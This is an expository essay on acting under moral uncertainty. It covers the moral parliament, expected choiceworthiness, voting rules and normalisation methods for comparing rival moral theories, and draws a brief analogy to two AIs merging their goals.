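# The moral parliament: bargaining between rival moral theories, and its likeness to merging two agents' goals

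## Moral uncertainty and merged agents: two problems of the same form

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly of delegates for the moral theories a person takes seriously. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct, and the person does what the assembly decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord as a way of acting sensibly without knowing which moral theory is correct. A similar arrangement appears in discussions of advanced AI, where two systems with different goals might stop competing and hand everything they own to a single successor that acts on a compromise between their goals.

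The first problem, moral uncertainty, differs from ignorance of the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a woman with £20 who can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She can be certain of these facts and still not know whether she may have the meal, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, and most of the modern literature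 appeared after Ted Lockhart's 2000 book on it.

The second predicament is much younger. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) started from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which means running a firm through people whose interests are not the firm's. Dai argued that two AIs have the same choice, but that merging could suit them far better. They build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions (numbers that represent what each prefers), check during construction that it will do so, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore end up as one agent, and returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability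 to coordinate at low cost*. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) objects that AIs may well have no explicit utility functions, in which case merging is hardly easier for them than for people. This raises a serious doubt about whether such a merged agent will ever exist, but leaves open what the compromise should be if one does.

Both problems involve several rankings of the same options, a weight on each ranking, and only one agent to act. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call comparing value across people and comparing it across moral theories "formally analogous". But a morally uncertain person's weights are degrees of belief, while the weights of two AIs with different goals depend on what each brings to the deal and what each could get without it. If two moral theories contradict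 each other, at least one is wrong, even if the person cannot yet tell which, whereas the two AIs need not be mistaken about anything. So an argument for a rule for combining the rankings may work for one problem and fail for the other, even where the arithmetic is identical.

### What the numbers mean

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks two rival moral theories are equally likely and rules out all others has a credence of 0.5 in each. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options from best to worst. Others also determine how much better one option is than another, so a number can represent each option's choiceworthiness.

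The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern devised the standard way of getting such numbers, for preferences in general. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. This order alone does not show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. To find out, we offer the agent a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, and raise *p* from 0 until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and getting B for certain. If that happens at *p* = 0.9, and we assign 0 to C and 1 to A, then B must be 0.9.

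Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this always works for an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must never run in a circle. A strict preference must not reverse when the probabilities change by a small enough amount, or when the same third lottery is mixed into both sides of a comparison. Such an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

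The procedure could have used any pair of numbers in place of 0 and 1, provided that A got the larger one. If a function *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *ku* + *c*, for any positive *k* and any *c*. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Every such change preserves the ratios between one agent's differences in utility, but a utility function contains no information about how those differences compare with another agent's. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

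In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories the same way. They identify a theory's choiceworthiness function with the utility function that represents the theory's ranking of gambles. This excludes some theories, including any that rank options in a circle and any that judge a gamble only by its worst outcome. Kantian ethics is also hard to fit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because it sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and does not make murder ten times as wrong as lying.

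### Four grant proposals

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who runs a philanthropic programme and has four applications to consider. He is sure that some form of utilitarianism is correct, meaning that he should do whatever produces the most total wellbeing, but he does not know whose wellbeing counts. He thinks it equally likely that all sentient creatures count, including rats, or that only humans do.

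| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| a1: cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| a3: local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| a4: migraine research that injects rats with one randomly selected chemical after another | −50 | 0 |

The sizes of the gaps within a column are meaningful. On the all-species view, a3 lies exactly halfway between a1 and a2, so a believer in that view would be indifferent between funding a3 and tossing a coin to choose between the other two. On the humans-only view, a3 is nine tenths of the way up from a2 to a1. However, a1's score of 10 in both columns does not mean that the two theories value it equally, unless we make some further assumption.

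Proposal a4 scores below a1, the cash transfers, on both theories (−50 against 10, and 0 against 10), so Abdullah can reject it without deciding anything about the moral status of rats. However, a4 can still affect the choice among the other proposals under some ways of putting the two columns on a common scale.

Any switch between a1, a2 and a3 raises the score on one view and lowers it on the other. Abdullah can also choose by lottery, and a lottery's score on each view is the probability-weighted average of its options' scores. A fair coin toss between a1 and a2 scores 15 on the all-species view and 5 on the humans-only view. Option a3 is better than this lottery because it also scores 15 on the all-species view but scores 9 on the humans-only view.

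The Pareto frontier is the set of options and lotteries that cannot be improved on for one view without loss to the other. Here it consists of a1, a2 and a3, the lotteries between a1 and a3, and the lotteries between a3 and a2. On a graph with one theory on each axis, it is a bent line with its corner at a3. Choosing a point on the frontier is uncontroversial, but there are arguments about which point to pick. The same arguments would arise if the two columns were the utility functions of two AIs deciding what their successor should fund.

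### Three baseline rules

The simplest proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which you have the highest credence and ignore the others. Abdullah would need to know only which theory that is and what it ranks first. His credence is split exactly evenly, so he has no favourite and the rule needs a tie-break. If he comes to think the all-species view even slightly more likely, he funds a2, and if he leans the other way, he funds a1, but he never funds a3.

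The best-known problem with this rule is that its advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Abdullah had a credence of 0.6 in the all-species view and 0.4 in the humans-only view, and so meant to fund a2. He then learns that the all-species view comes in two versions, which differ slightly over insects, and finds them equally plausible. Each version now has a credence of 0.3, so the humans-only view becomes his favourite and he funds a1 instead, even though he is as confident as before that animals count. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism divides it evenly among ten variants, at 9% each, and so follows ethical egoism, which has 10%.

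Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed to count two views as one theory only if they could never disagree about what to do. That removes the arbitrariness, but MacAskill and colleagues object that almost everybody will then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. They describe a person with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Under the rule, she must act as a utilitarian even when all 98 versions forbid it. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can lead a person through a series of choices that every theory she has any credence in ranks below some other series she could have chosen.

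My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by selecting the option most likely to be permissible. To apply it, one must know whether each theory permits each option, but nothing more. It can select a different option from My Favourite Theory, as in a case that Newberry and Ord call Kira's Dinner. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, in which case she should order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely prohibited. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, but My Favourite Option selects linguine with clams, which is permissible with probability 0.5 (the 30% and the 20% together).

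Neither rule accounts for stakes. In Abdullah's case, a1 and a2 each have a 0.5 chance of being the best option and a3 has none, so My Favourite Option excludes a3 even though it scores within a point of the top on the humans-only view. If the humans-only score of a2 were lowered from 0 to −1,000, so that the leaflets would be a disaster if only humans count, a2 would still tie with a1.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, does respond to stakes. It tells a person to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, each theory weighted by its credence. With two theories the quantity to maximise is

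*p*₁ · CW₁(*a*) + *p*₂ · CW₂(*a*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the credences and CW₁(*a*) and CW₂(*a*) are the scores of option *a*. Taking the grant table at face value, with credences of 0.5, a1 averages 10, a2 also averages 10, a3 averages 12 and a4 averages −25. Abdullah funds the disease eradication, and he would go on funding it at any credence in the all-species view between about 0.17 and 0.64. In Kira's case the scores are missing, but Newberry and Ord think it plausible that MEC would send her to the lentil curry, since a slightly better meal is a small thing beside the slaughter of creatures that may matter morally.

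The case for MEC rests mainly on an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual matter, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken. The analogy gives some support for using MEC when a person is in doubt, but it does not apply to two AIs that are certain of their goals. Dai's merged agent maximises a sum of the same form, but the usual justification for doing so is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

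MEC requires a common scale, which the grant table does not supply. The averages above treat a point in one column as worth the same as a point in the other. Multiplying the humans-only column by ten would represent that theory just as well, but a1 would then average 55 and a3 52.5, so the cash transfers would win. Dividing the original column by ten instead would make a2 win, with 10 against 7.95 for a3. At equal credences, a3 wins only if one humans-only point is worth between five ninths of an all-species point and five all-species points. A claim like this, that a difference on one theory matters more than a given difference on another, is an intertheoretic comparison, and philosophers disagree about whether such claims make sense.

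Even if a common scale is found, it creates a risk of fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because it posits enormous stakes. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces fanaticism, the difficulty of finding a common scale, and the narrow range of theories that MEC can handle to the way the rule assigns values to options.

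### The objection that no rule is needed

All three rules assume that there is something a person ought to do given her moral doubts, which some philosophers deny. On the view Brian Weatherson calls externalism, what someone ought to do depends on the moral truth and her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about morality. So Abdullah ought to fund a2 if the all-species view is correct and a1 if the humans-only view is. He cannot tell which view is correct, but a3 is wrong on both.

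Weatherson argues that letting moral doubts guide one's actions requires a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He regards this desire as a kind of fetish, since a good person cares about things like suffering and honesty and needs no further concern for rightness as such. Elizabeth Harman argues that if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse people from blame, and she holds that it does not. Brian Hedden objects that any rule for acting on moral doubts would need intertheoretic comparisons, which he thinks nobody can provide.

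Defenders of such rules usually reply with examples. In one from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor named Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The human would survive with a welfare of 50 if given the whole vial, and the chimpanzee with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, each patient reaches 49. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts in full and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views (49 against a possible 50, or 98 against a possible 100), while giving the whole vial to either patient might be gravely wrong. Not splitting it seems reckless. If so, there is a sense of "ought" in which Susan ought to do something she knows is not the best act.

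They answer the fetishism objection by saying that a person can care both about suffering and about whether her acts are right. They add that someone who cared only about suffering would be deficient, because discovering that she had been wrong about morality ought to change what she cares about. They reply to Harman that Susan, who has weighed all the evidence she could get, has an excuse that a person who never bothered to think would lack.

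Susan's case is a persuasive argument that some norm governs action under moral doubt. It is a much weaker argument against Hedden, because Susan's two views agree on the value of a unit of human welfare and differ only over the chimpanzee, so their stakes can be compared directly. The wider dispute is also unresolved. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), who write about dividing one's resources between moral theories, acknowledge the sceptics in a footnote but do not argue the point. Two AIs considering a merger can ignore the dispute, since they are drawn to compromise by the prospect of gain.

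Anyone who wants to form a compromise, on behalf of a torn person or two AIs, has to take several steps in order. The first is to decide how to handle the stakes, either by fixing what a point in one column is worth in the other or by using a rule that needs no exchange rate. The second is to choose the rule, which might be a vote, a bargain or a division of the budget, and which may need a provision for when the parties fail to agree. The third is to set the scope. The four grants could be decided on their own or as a small part of a much larger package, in which a theory that loses on leaflets might win on something where it has more at stake. The fourth is to test the resulting procedure in software and with people. The last is to use the results to judge what kind of agent the procedure has produced, and whether a merged AI amounts to a single mind with a parliament whose seats are permanently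 fixed.

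## Putting rival theories on a common scale

Abdullah cannot maximise expected choiceworthiness without an exchange rate between the two columns of the grant table. The disease eradication (a3) wins only if one humans-only point is worth between 5/9 and 5 all-species points. His credences do not determine the rate, and neither do the two theories, since each theory fixes only how the gaps within its own column compare. The zero points do not affect the ranking, because adding a constant to a column changes every option's average by the same amount.

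### Whether theories share a unit

Several philosophers think no such rate exists. Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that a person in moral doubt should act on the theory most likely to be right, and called weighing an act's importance across theories "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". Gustafsson and Torpman used the same premise to support My Favourite Theory. John Broome holds that most theories of value have units that cannot be compared, so expected value can rarely help someone who is uncertain about value.

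The most general argument for scepticism about a common scale relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If a theory meets their conditions, its ranking of options and gambles determines its scores, except for the zero point and the unit. So if a theory consists only of that ranking, nothing about it could determine how much one of its points is worth compared with a point on another theory.

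Even closely related theories can lack a shared unit. Under utilitarianism, an extra year of good life is equally valuable whoever gets it, while under prioritarianism it is more valuable for people who have had less. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill and colleagues show that one saved life can't serve as the common unit, because the exchange rate between the theories would depend on whose life was saved. Suppose that a drug would give Annie nine more years, and that under prioritarianism the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. If Annie is 16, saving her is worth 9 under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism (√25 − √16), so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If she is 64, the values are 9 and about 0.54 (√73 − √64), so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian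 ones.

Even when two theories share a natural unit, using it can let one theory dominate the other. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by wellbeing per person. Hedden, who thinks nobody can supply comparisons between theories, equates a unit of one with a unit of the other, then considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. The gain in the total is billions of times larger than the loss in the average, so MEC favours the policy unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. If the two theories' stakes were instead equated in a world with an astronomically large population, the average view would decide almost everything. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that the total view wins.

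Jacob Ross reversed the sceptical argument. He argued that if theories were incomparable, there would be no basis for rational choice among most of our options, which is absurd, so theories must be comparable. But a rule that needs no comparison might still provide a basis for choice. MacAskill and colleagues instead reject the premise that a theory is nothing more than its ranking. They propose a universal scale of choiceworthiness, on which rival theories place the options at different points. Two theories could then rank all options and gambles identically but differ over how much is at stake. This would make the exchange rate a fact that Abdullah could be right or wrong about, but the account does not specify the rate.

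Abdullah's theories are easier to relate than most, because both value human wellbeing in the same way and differ only over animals. Suppose a score of 0 stands for funding nothing in both columns. Then the 10 points for cash transfers in each column represent the same benefit to the same people, so the rate is 1 and a3 wins with an average of 12. But Abdullah can work this out only from the content of the theories, not from their rankings, and he would have no similar basis for comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights.

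### Theories that only rank

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires averaging numerical scores, which some theories don't provide. MacAskill and colleagues interpret Kant's ethics as one such theory, because it ranks wrongs without specifying how much worse one is than another. Absolute prohibitions cause a related problem. If a theory forbids taking any chance of murder, however small, for the sake of a lesser good, then no gamble that might lead to murder is exactly as good as a middling option, so no finite score can represent how bad the theory considers murder.

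A very large finite score is not a safe substitute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views assign the same value to a life, then under MEC this person should not lie even to save billions of people.

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use voting. In their main example, a judge, Julia, must rule on a murder charge against Smith, whom she believes to be innocent, while a crowd threatens to riot if he goes free. She can convict him (A), call a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks these A, B, C, 34% in a common-sense view that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% in a duty-based view that ranks them C, B, A. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite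 Option both select conviction, even though Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best and has 65% credence that conviction is the worst option.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. When there are ties, it also subtracts a point for each option ranked above. Weighting each theory's points by Julia's credence in that theory gives 0.70 for conviction, 1.34 for a retrial and 0.96 for acquittal, so Julia calls a retrial.

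Many voting theorists prefer rules that elect the option that beats every other head-to-head, whenever there is one. A retrial would win under those rules too. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because raising the credence in a theory can lead to an outcome that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has four plans and some credence in each of five moral views. They apply a popular rule of this kind, which selects the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. When the commander's credence in one view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the winner changes from that view's second choice to its third. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every rule in the family has this defect. The Borda count does not, and it is the only rule of its type that also declares a complete tie whenever each pair of options divides the credence evenly.

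The Borda count is a poor choice when the theories assign numerical values to the options. Like My Favourite Option, it doesn't take into account how close a3 comes to the top on the humans-only view. It produces a three-way tie between a1, a2 and a3, because a3 comes second in both columns and the other two each come first once and last once.

A person may have credence both in theories whose scores can be compared and in theories that only rank options. Combining the comparable theories first, then weighing the result against the ranking-only theories, can also make an option lose because a theory that favours it has gained credence. Suppose that a ranking-only theory with credence 4/9 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst. One comparable theory, with credence 2/9, scores them 20, 10 and 0, and another, with credence 3/9, scores them 0, 10 and 20. The two comparable theories together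 favour C and have 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the person drops the 2/9 theory, which favours A, the ranking-only theory has 4/7 of the remaining credence and A wins. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend a single step instead, which treats the Borda points of ranking-only theories as scores and adjusts them to the same spread as the other theories' scores.

### Equal ranges

For theories that have numbers but no known exchange rate, Lockhart proposed a general method in his 2000 book. His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories treats the best available option as equally right on every theory, and the worst available option as equally right too. To apply it, one subtracts a theory's lowest score from each of its scores and divides by its range, which is the gap between its highest and lowest scores:

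(CW(*a*) − min) / (max − min).

Every theory's scores now run from 0 to 1. If we leave a4 aside for now, the all-species scores of a1, a2 and a3 become 0, 1 and 0.5, and the humans-only scores become 1, 0 and 0.9. Since the credences are equal, we can add the columns. The totals are 1, 1 and 1.4, so Abdullah funds a3.

Andrew Sepielli objected that equalising the range of each theory's scores is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between each theory's best score and its mean. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection in 1970 to the corresponding rule for people, and suggested an alternative that amounts to equalising the gap between the mean and the worst score.

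Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that these alternatives are demonstrably worse, because they treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory gives nine options a score of 10 and one option 0, while its mirror image gives one option 10 and nine options 0. The best score is 1 point above the mean on the first theory and 9 points above it on the second. Equalising that gap would multiply the first theory's scores by nine relative to the second's, whereas equalising the ranges would change neither, since both already run from 0 to 10.

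However, the range depends only on the two extreme options, which gives too much weight to theories that sort everything into two classes. In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value, where the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

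### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend equalising a measure of spread that every option affects. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from their mean. With *n* options and a mean score of μ, it is

σ² = (1/*n*) Σ (CW(*a*) − μ)²,

and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. The normalised score of an option is (CW(*a*) − μ)/σ, so it counts how many standard deviations the option is above or below the theory's average.

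On the all-species view, the scores of a1, a2 and a3 have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 4.08, so they normalize to −1.22, 1.22 and 0. On the humans-only view, the mean is 6.33 and the standard deviation is about 4.50, so the scores normalize to 0.82, −1.41 and 0.59. The totals are about −0.41, −0.18 and 0.59, so a3 wins again.

Normalising by variance has an advantage over equalising ranges when theories distribute their scores differently. Suppose there are 200 options. One theory scores half of them 0 and half of them 1, while another scores one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 198 at 0.5. The first theory's range is 2 standard deviations and the second's is 20. Normalising by variance therefore makes the step from wrong to right on the first theory worth a tenth of the second theory's full range, whereas equalising ranges would make it worth the full range. How much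 this would help Sophie depends on how rare the extreme outcomes are among the options.

The main argument for variance is that it gives theories an "equal say", which means that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what a person does. This idea is made precise in two ways. The first treats a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Without a4, the all-species view is the point (10, 20, 15). A theory that gives every option the same score lies on the diagonal line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and it has no influence on any decision. The further a theory is from that line, the more it can change the outcome. The distance is √*n* times the standard deviation, which is about 7.07 for the all-species view and 7.79 for the humans-only view. Placing the theories at equal distances from the line therefore means giving them equal variances.

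This assumes that distance means ordinary straight-line distance. The same argument supports equalising ranges if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and equalising the average distance from the median if distance is the sum of the differences. The authors prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that this may be a matter of mathematical taste.

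Their second argument measures influence as voting power. Suppose a person does not yet know which theories she will find plausible, and then adds a little credence to one of them. This changes her choice between two options only if they were almost tied before. The wider the gap between the options on that theory, the larger the lead the added credence can overturn, so the chance of a change is proportional to the gap. Giving every theory the same chance of changing a decision would therefore mean equalising the average gap between pairs of options, not the variance. But getting a decision right matters more when more is at stake. Multiplying the chance of a change by the size of the resulting improvement, which is also the gap, gives the gap squared, and the average squared gap between pairs of options is exactly twice the variance.

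The second argument is better because it explains why squares should be involved. But it still assumes that the person's initial ignorance takes a particular form, in which, for example, no option is more likely than another to turn out better. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which uses the result for agents with different goals, describes these assumptions as relatively strong. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adapts variance normalisation to trained agents that make a sequence of decisions.

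### How a hopeless proposal changes the winner

So far these calculations have left out a4, the migraine research that is worse than the cash transfers on both theories. Including it changes the result:

| Proposal | Range, without a4 | Range, with a4 | Variance, without a4 | Variance, with a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: cash transfers | 1.00 | **1.86** | −0.41 | **1.50** |
| a2: vegan leaflets | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
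| a3: disease eradication | **1.40** | 1.83 | **0.59** | 1.47 |
| a4: migraine research | – | 0.00 | – | −2.72 |

With the migraine research (a4) on the list, the cash transfers narrowly beat the disease eradication (a3) under both methods. The migraine research scores −50 on the all-species view, which stretches that theory's range from 10 to 70. Dividing by 70 instead of 10 makes the differences between the other three proposals a seventh as large. The humans-only range stays at 10, so one humans-only point becomes worth 7 all-species points, but a3 wins only if it is worth less than 5. Under variance normalisation, this rate rises from about 0.91 to 5.96. If the migraine research had been less cruel and scored above −30, a3 would still have won on equal ranges.

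Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among a1, a2 and a3 exactly as he would have if nobody had submitted a4. The rate of 7 is also hard to accept in itself. Abdullah's two theories agree on what human wellbeing is worth, yet this rate makes a given benefit to people count seven times as much if animals do not matter as if they do. Normalising theories discards any common ground of this kind.

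Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by measuring the spread only over the options on the Pareto frontier. Since a4 is not on the frontier, both ranges go back to 10, the totals for a1, a2 and a3 return to 1, 1 and 1.4, and a3 wins.

The repair stops dominated options from changing the result, but other options that nobody would choose can still change it. Suppose a fifth application scores 21 on the all-species view and −100 on the humans-only view. It is on the frontier, because nothing else scores as high on the all-species view. The ranges become 11 and 110, so a humans-only point is worth a tenth of an all-species point. The leaflets now win with 1.82, against 1.45 for the disease eradication and 1 for the fifth application. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, some dependence of this sort is unavoidable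 for any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and does not make one theory a dictator.

Another weakness of variance is that it depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the cash transfers in the original four proposals could go to any of ten districts, all equally good on both theories. If Abdullah lists these as ten separate options, the exchange rate falls from 5.96 to about 4.62 and a3 beats the cash transfers after all, even though nothing morally important has changed. Ranges don't have this problem, because repeating a score doesn't change the highest or lowest score.

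MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, or measure, with the measures adding up to 1. Someone who splits an option in two must also split its measure, so the variance stays the same. The measure also lets them normalise many theories that have no best or worst option, provided that extreme scores are rare enough. Lockhart's method cannot handle such theories. But somebody has to choose the measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities for the options, before any evidence comes in, so that the exchange rate does not shift whenever she learns something, though few people could write those probabilities down.

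### This menu or every menu

All of these calculations measure spread over the proposals on Abdullah's desk, an approach that Sen called narrow. What he called a broad approach measures it over all the options a person might ever face. This gives the same exchange rate every time, so adding a4 would not change it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because every narrow method can produce cyclic choices. In their example, one theory has credence 0.4 and ranks three options, from best to worst, C, B, A. Two other theories have credence 0.3 each and rank them A, C, B and B, A, C. When only two options are available, a narrow method must give 1 to the better one and 0 to the worse one on every theory, so each option's total is the combined credence of the theories that prefer it. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

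Whether to tell a small lie may matter little according to utilitarianism and a great deal according to Kantianism. A broad method can account for this difference because it scales each theory across all decisions. A narrow method scales the theories separately within each decision, so it gives them equal stakes every time, even when the decision is trivial according to one of them.

In their book of the same year, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively favour narrow methods, although two of them also co-wrote the paper. Using a broad method would require knowing where funding a leaflet campaign ranks among all possible actions, and they see no way of finding out. They accept that under a narrow method the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. In one of their examples, a manager using the Borda count should hire candidate C, but should hire B if A, who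 was never going to get the job, withdraws. They are not greatly troubled by this, and cite work by Arif Ahmed suggesting that someone whose choices go in circles across different sets of options cannot be exploited. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad methods are hard to use, but say they are trying to state what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure that anyone can follow.

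Neither position helps Abdullah much. He could compromise by measuring the spread over the kinds of proposal his programme normally receives. That would keep the exchange rate constant from one round of grants to the next, and he could estimate it from his files.

### Two ways around Arrow's theorem

Economists have faced a similar choice in combining individual preferences. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining them into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, attribute this result to two conditions that limit what information the rule may use. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking of the options on the menu not depend on what people think of options that are not on it. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it, requires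 that removing an option not change the ranking of those that remain.

They argue that each condition can exclude information that matters. In an example from David Pearce, four of five children prefer *x* to *y* because they get 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. To see how little the extra toy matters to the first four, we need to know how they would rank outcomes in which they themselves die, even if no such outcome is on the menu. Sen's example of a dinner guest, who may politely leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two, counts against menu independence.

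Peitler and Schlag require throughout that the social ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, respect unanimous preferences, and not depend on who holds which preferences. They relax the two information conditions one at a time. The relaxed versions use comparable options. An option is comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options under consideration, so nobody finds it better than their best other option or worse than their worst.

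The first theorem keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives but relaxes menu independence, so that only the removal of comparable options must leave the ranking unchanged. The only rule that meets these conditions is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the menu and add them up. The second theorem keeps menu independence but relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that preferences about options outside the menu may matter unless those options are comparable. The only rule is then to rescale from 0 to 1 over all possible options, and add. Both theorems require at least 2*n* + 4 possible options, where *n* is the number of people.

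The proof begins with Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that the social ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag add one extra option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. Since the rule may not depend on who is who, it must rank these options equally. When everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, the options can rank equally only if the weights are equal. The extra options are comparable, so removing them cannot change the ranking.

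The first theorem justifies Lockhart's rule, including its treatment of a4, the migraine research. The research is not comparable to the other proposals, because no lottery over a1, a2 and a3 scores as low as −50 on the all-species view, so the relaxed condition allows it to affect the result. The ten districts are comparable to one another, and variance normalisation violates the condition because adding them changes its result. The choice between ranges and variances depends on whether options in the middle of the scale should affect the exchange rate. Peitler and Schlag assume that they should not, but Sophie's case suggests that they should.

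Equal ranges can overturn standard economic advice. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35 if allowed to set separate prices, and charges everyone $30 if not. Consumer surplus, the usual measure of buyers' benefit in money, is $82,500 under the single price and $71,250 under separate prices. But Peitler and Schlag then rescale each group's surplus by the most that group could get in this market. On this scale, switching from separate prices to the single price lowers students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises adults from 0.25 to only about 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices therefore score higher overall.

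The authors recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can actually achieve, and the setting-based rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need to be consistent across them. By that reasoning, Abdullah, who has new applications every year, should use the setting-based rule. But if proposals as bad as a4 are a normal part of his setting, the rate will be 7 every year, and he will fund cash transfers over disease eradication even in years when nobody proposes to inject rats.

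### From persons to theories

Apart from the weights, the mathematics is the same whether a column represents a person or a theory. Peitler and Schlag require the rule to treat all parties alike, which is unsuitable for theories with unequal credences. One can get around this by representing a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another as three voters with one set of preferences and two with another. Their theorems allow voters with identical preferences, unlike an earlier result of the same kind by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens.

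The moral case for normalising applies less easily to theories than to people. If one person in a group has far more intense preferences than everybody else, it may be unfair to let that person decide everything, and rescaling prevents this. But as Sepielli points out, nobody can be unfair to a theory. If a decision matters little on one theory and a great deal on another, a person who gives them equal weight has misdescribed her situation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They more confidently defend it as a limit on fanaticism when true comparisons would let a single theory settle every decision, and as a way to decide when there are no true comparisons. These are reasons for a person to adopt equal say as a policy, but they do not show how the theories really compare.

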